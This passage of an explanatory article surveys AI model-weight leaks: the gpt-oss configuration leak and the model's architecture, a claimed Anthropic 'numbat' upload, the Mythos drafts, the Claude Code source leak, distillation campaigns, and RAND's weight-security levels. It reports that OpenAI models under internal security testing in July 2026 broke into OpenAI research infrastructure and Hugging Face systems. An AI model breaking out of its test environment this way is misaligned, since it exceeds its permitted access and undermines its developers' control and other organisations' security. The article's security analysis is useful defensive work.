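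| Layers | 36 | Article quoted by OpenAI | 36 |
| Experts per layer | 128, with 4 active | TAO Daily | 128, with 4 active |
| Vocabulary | "Huge" | TAO Daily | 201,088 tokens |
| Attention | Sliding window | TAO Daily | Sliding window alternating with full attention |
| File size | About 65 GB | frontpage | 60.8 GiB |
| Number format | FP4 | frontpage | MXFP4 for the experts |
| Smaller model | Dense | frontpage | 32 experts per layer, with 4 active |

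The configuration file gave the correct numbers of layers and experts. Software needs these values to run the model, so OpenAI could not have used a file with wrong ones either. The 120 billion parameters in the model's name was rounded up, as Meta had rounded 69 billion up to 70 billion. The two file sizes also agree, because 60.8 GiB is 65.3 billion bytes.

A large vocabulary was a modest clue that the files came from OpenAI. According to the model card, gpt-oss uses the vocabulary OpenAI built for GPT-4o, extended with tokens that mark the parts of a conversation.

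The report of sliding-window attention was correct but incomplete, because only half the layers use it. In those layers, each token can attend to only 128 tokens, while in the other half it can attend to all the preceding text. This saves memory, because the windowed layers can discard older keys and values. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the 18 full-attention layers need about 4.8 GB for keys and values at 16 bits per number. If all 36 layers used full attention, they would need twice as much.

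The number format was nearly right. FP4 stores each weight in four bits, and MXFP4 adds an eight-bit scale for every block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The developer Tim Kellogg noticed the resemblance on the day of the release and wondered whether the leak had been real after all (Kellogg (2025), in *gpt-oss, OpenAI's open weights model*). But OpenAI used MXFP4 only for the experts and introduced it after pretraining, so it did not train the whole model in four bits from the start.

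The format also accounts for the file's size. The feed-forward parts hold 114.71 billion weights, which take up 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits each. The other 2.12 billion take up 4.2 GB at 16 bits each. The total of 65.1 GB is within half a per cent of the actual size.

People were most wrong about the smaller model. It uses 3.61 billion of its 20.91 billion weights for each token, but a commenter on Hacker News called it dense, meaning that it would use all of them. *Horizon Alpha Launch*, a timeline of discussions on Discord, repeats the claim. A dense model of the same size would read almost six times as many weights per token and be much slower on a home computer. The number in a model's name doesn't show whether it is dense, so the claim may have been a guess.

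Another commenter apparently thought the larger model would use 20 billion weights per token and expected it to run about five times as fast as a dense one. The leaked details allowed a much better estimate. Each expert holds about 24.9 million weights (three matrices of 2,880 × 2,880), so four experts in each of 36 layers hold 3.6 billion. The attention parts add just under 1 billion and the matrix that scores the vocabulary adds about 0.6 billion, bringing the total to 5.1 billion. The larger model therefore uses about a twenty-third of its weights for each token.

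### Running gpt-oss before its release

Someone who had copied all the gpt-oss files before they disappeared would still have struggled to run the model properly, because its layers differ from Llama's in ways that cannot be fully worked out from the shapes of the matrices. OpenAI's model card describes the function in the feed-forward layers as "unconventional" because it limits extreme values and adds a residual connection around part of the calculation.

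The attention mechanism in gpt-oss is unusual too. In an ordinary model, a token with score s gets a share of attention equal to exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens, so the shares always add up to 1. gpt-oss adds exp(b) to that sum, where b is a number that each head learns in training. If two tokens each have a score of 0 and b is 2, an ordinary head gives each token half its attention. A gpt-oss head gives each about 11 per cent and leaves the rest unused, so the head can ignore the text when none of it is relevant.

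A program written for Llama could perhaps have been made to load the files, but without these changes the model's answers would have been poor. The user would also have needed the right prompt format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a new format called harmony, which separates the model's reasoning from its final answer, and considers correct use of it critical to good results. People who judged an early copy without knowing this could have made the same mistake as LLaMA's first users, who blamed the model for poor results caused by bad settings.

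OpenAI solved these problems for everyone on 5 August by publishing working code and a tool for the prompt format. It had also arranged beforehand for llama.cpp, Ollama and other popular programs to support the models.

The company also joked about the leak in its announcement. In one example, a user tells gpt-oss-120b that details about it have leaked and asks how many experts it has per layer. Because a language model cannot inspect its own configuration file, the model searches the web, calling its browsing tool 27 times in a row at one point, and finds the answer in an article about the leak.

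### What an early copy is worth

A copy that appears a day or two before the official release has little practical value for most people. The leaked Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 18 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. By then Meta was close to releasing the model itself, along with an 8-bit version that needed half the memory.

The official copies also came with legal permission. Meta's new licence was the first to let developers use Llama's output to improve other models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. A company that built a product on the leaked files would have taken a legal risk to start a few days earlier.

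Competitors might value early information about a model more than early use of it, and the small configuration file gave them most of gpt-oss's layout four days before release. But Fortune (2025) reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had said before the release that the architecture used publicly known parts. The model card supports this, since it cites earlier published work for nearly every component.

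The leaked configuration did not describe the training, which competitors would have found harder to copy. OpenAI disclosed some of it in the card. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, and its knowledge ends in June 2024. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training text and later taught the model to reason with methods similar to those for its o3 model. The card gives the amount of text only as "trillions of tokens", so outsiders cannot calculate the training computation precisely even from the official release.

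An early copy matters much more if the developer then decides against release. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended partly on a safety test in which its staff fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber attacks, as a malicious user might. They found that even this version did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk. If the weights had spread before the test and the result had been worse, OpenAI could have cancelled the release, but it could not have recalled the copies.

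## Leaks at closed frontier labs that did not expose weights

As of 5 December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a leading closed model's weights becoming public. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's main GPT models and Google's large Gemini models, are those that people can use only through servers. This excludes Gemini Nano, which Google had already put on users' devices, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI was about to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both had serious security failures in 2026, but the only things outsiders are known to have obtained were documents, source code and the use of a model.

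### The numbat upload

*numbat*, an anonymous upload on Hugging Face, would be an exception if it were genuine. The uploader, burner22, describes it as a checkpoint of an unreleased Anthropic model, taken 1,830,000 steps into a training run of about 1.96 million. According to the description, the model has about 14 trillion weights, 114 layers and 1,224 experts, and uses 48 of those experts plus a shared one for each token. The weights supposedly fill 772 files totalling 7.72 TB. The description lists only the first file, and the uploader tells readers to be patient about the rest.

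The file size and the number of weights are consistent. The files use the NVFP4 format, which stores each weight in four bits and adds an eight-bit scale for every 16 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, 7.72 TB holds 13.7 trillion weights. But a forger could have calculated matching figures, and Anthropic has published none for this model, so outsiders cannot check the size against the developer's own figures as they could with LLaMA and Llama 3.1 405B.

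burner22's other arguments are also weak. The name "numbat" supposedly comes from a comment in Anthropic's source code, but that code had leaked in March 2026 and anyone could have copied the name. burner22 also stresses that the quantized numbers and their scales are consistent throughout the files, which would be equally true of random numbers that someone had quantized correctly. The story has an oddity too. NVFP4 is a format from the chip company Nvidia, yet burner22 says Anthropic used it for tests on Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

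Anyone with all the files could run the model and measure how well it predicts text. A good result would show that someone had trained a very large model, but not who. Arthur Mensch's admission settled that question for miqu. Without a working model or an admission, the upload is only an anonymous claim, and a hoax seems the most likely explanation.

### The Mythos drafts

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* attributes the leak to the company's content management system, which made uploaded files public by default. After *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the exposure on 26 March, Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already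 testing the model.

Two versions of the post later appeared online. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) noted that they differed only in the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anthropic called them early drafts. Both described a new class of model that was larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, which had been Anthropic's top class until then.

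The phrase "larger than Opus" reveals little about the architecture, because Anthropic had not published Opus's size either. Within two days, people on social media were claiming that Mythos had 10 trillion weights, a figure that solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos* lists as unverified. The drafts were good evidence that the model existed and of how Anthropic planned to present it, but their claims about its abilities were the company's own publicity.

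### The Claude Code source

On 31 March, five days after the first report on Mythos, Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the leak comprised about 500,000 lines in 1,900 files and did not include the model's weights. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* explains that a routine update included a debugging file by mistake. The file pointed to an archive of the complete source on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou quickly found it, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub.

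Claude Code is a harness, software that connects a model to other tools. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it sends the request to Anthropic's servers with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model might respond with a request for a certain file. The harness opens the file on the user's computer and sends back the contents, and this repeats until the model has finished. The model runs entirely on the servers, so the harness needs no weights.

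The code showed competitors how Anthropic instructs the model, which tools it provides and how it limits their use. It also contained dozens of finished but unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away, and some internal data on model performance. Axios considered Anthropic's plans the main new information, since outside developers had already worked out much of how the tool operated. An early version had also leaked in February 2025.

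Such code is poor evidence about the model itself. The same harness could work with a model of 100 billion weights or one of 10 trillion, if the replies came back in the right format. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX thought the code might help attackers understand the architecture of Anthropic's models. It could certainly help them understand how Anthropic deploys the models, but it contained no matrices to measure or compare. Paz also took references to Capybara as further evidence that a launch was near, which is a reasonable inference. He predicted a fast and a slow version because Capybara's maximum text length appeared to be longer, but this is largely a guess, since text length does not determine how many versions a company will sell.

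Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Paz suspected that someone had bypassed the usual checks, which Anthropic denied.

International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hacktron AI reached private OpenAI code during security testing in September 2026. A company's internal code may reveal more than the code of a product like Claude Code if it includes the programs that train or run the models. Even those programs would give outsiders only a model's design, not its weights.

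### Unauthorised use of Mythos

In April Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Mythos so they could find weaknesses in their software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private Discord group gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor.

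The group reportedly gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. The headline nevertheless describes the model as leaked.

David Lindner of Contrast Security estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies could use Mythos, which made unauthorised access almost inevitable. Meta had eventually approved about 4,000 researchers for LLaMA, so the two groups may have been similar in size. In both cases, unauthorised people soon gained access. Unlike the LLaMA leaker, the Discord group had no files to pass on, only a way to reach the server.

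### What OpenAI and Hugging Face said about weights in July

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security test broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in their *AISN #78* headline that internal models had escaped. "Escaped" refers to what the models did outside their test environment, and doesn't mean that copies of their weights left the company.

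OpenAI (2026) said the most capable model involved was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. By 28 July the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, adds that the company quarantined the prototype's weights. These steps protect the weights from later theft, but they cannot show whether a copy had already left the company, and OpenAI did not address that question in either post.

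Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. That finding is about whether files were altered, not whether unreleased weights were stolen. The statement would have been more informative if it had also covered private models, since developers can store weights on Hugging Face before a release. When it appeared on 16 July, the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

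In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 7 per cent that anyone would confirm before 2027 that the models had copied out any OpenAI weights (*Will it be confirmed before 2027*). This forecast combines the chance that a theft occurred with the chance that it would be confirmed by the deadline. It could therefore mean a 14 per cent chance of theft with even odds of confirmation, or a 70 per cent chance of theft with a one in ten chance of confirmation, although nothing OpenAI has published supports so high a chance of theft.

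### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training a second model on the first one's answers. The Stanford team used this method, called distillation, for Alpaca.

Suppose at some point in a text, the first model outputs the word "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. The person training the second model sees only the output words, not the probabilities. If the second model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average training error over many examples is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.611 at q = 0.7. Reducing the error therefore moves the second model's probabilities towards the first's, but only for the kinds of text that the competitor has collected.

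In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), one campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges and sought Claude's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic said the companies used fraudulent accounts and stolen credit cards, secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and bought transcripts from resellers. The accusation rests largely on account records that only Anthropic can examine.

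The reported campaign was about 2,900 times as large as Alpaca's set of 52,000 examples. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, the campaign produced 151 billion tokens, equal to about 1 per cent of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is a very large amount for fine-tuning but far too little to replace a large model's original training, so any company using the answers would still have needed a capable base model of its own.

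*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes growing concern in the US government and among AI companies, and reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Martindale thought direct attacks might be fairly easy to stop, but purchases of other people's conversations much harder. A developer can close a suspicious account but can't control a transcript that a legitimate customer has sold.

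Stolen weights would give a competitor the complete model, including abilities nobody had thought to ask about. Comparing weights, as with miqu and Llama 2, could help identify stolen weights but does not reveal distillation, so investigators have to look for distillation in account records or in answers that resemble the original model's too closely.

### Why these weights are harder to steal than LLaMA or miqu

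LLaMA and miqu leaked after their developers gave copies to outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI normally give customers access to a server instead, so a customer's employee has no weights to leak. The weights must still be on every server cluster that answers requests, and cloud companies own some of those machines.

| | LLaMA | miqu | A leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held copies | Meta and approved researchers | Mistral and several early customers | The developer, partly on cloud companies' machines |
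| Size of the files | 131 GB for the largest model | 25.5 to 48.8 GB | Undisclosed, probably much larger |
| Hardware to run it | One 80 GB processor, at 8 bits per weight | Two gaming cards, for the four-bit version | Probably one or more large servers |

A model's size alone would do little to stop a determined thief. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion 8-bit weights would take up 2 TB. At the 40 megabytes per second that Shawn Presser's mirror of LLaMA reached, someone could download it in 14 hours. Running it would take at least 25 processors with 80 GB of memory each, which a company or government could afford but few hobbyists could.

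A large file is easier to notice when someone copies it out, though. A server that writes answers for 100 people, at 50 tokens per second each, sends about 20 kilobytes of text per second. If the developer limited the server's outgoing traffic to that rate, copying out a 2 TB file would take more than three years. This works only if the limit covers every route out of the server and an intruder cannot switch it off.

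RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights recommends keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | Up to $10,000 |
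| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, so the incidents of 2026 do not show where either company falls on this scale. Reaching Mythos apparently took only a contractor and some guesswork, which an amateur could manage, but a developer may guard its weights much more carefully than its customers' connections or its draft blog posts. The July incident is more worrying because it involved OpenAI's research infrastructure.

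In the August post OpenAI promised to restrict access to weights further, isolate its test environments better and keep riskier systems off the internet. One aim is to prevent a breach of one system from spreading to others. OpenAI did not say how many people or machines could read its weights, or which of RAND's levels it had reached, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvement is.

### Thefts that would stay secret

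The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because someone posted the weights for anyone to download. A government or competitor that stole a closed model would have good reason to keep it secret, since publishing the weights would alert the developer and give rivals the same advantage. The public record is therefore biased towards leaks that were shared openly. The hardware needed for very large models worsens this bias because it discourages the hobbyists who share files more than the organisations that would keep them private.

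Lindner argued that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China must have done so already. This is speculation about access to the model rather than its weights. But the weights could have been stolen without a public copy appearing, and the developer might not have noticed the theft or might have told only the authorities.

Reporting rules may not reveal such a theft either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's rules may not have covered the model mainly responsible for the July incident. A developer's duty to report serious incidents begins when it puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. Even when the rules apply, developers report to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.
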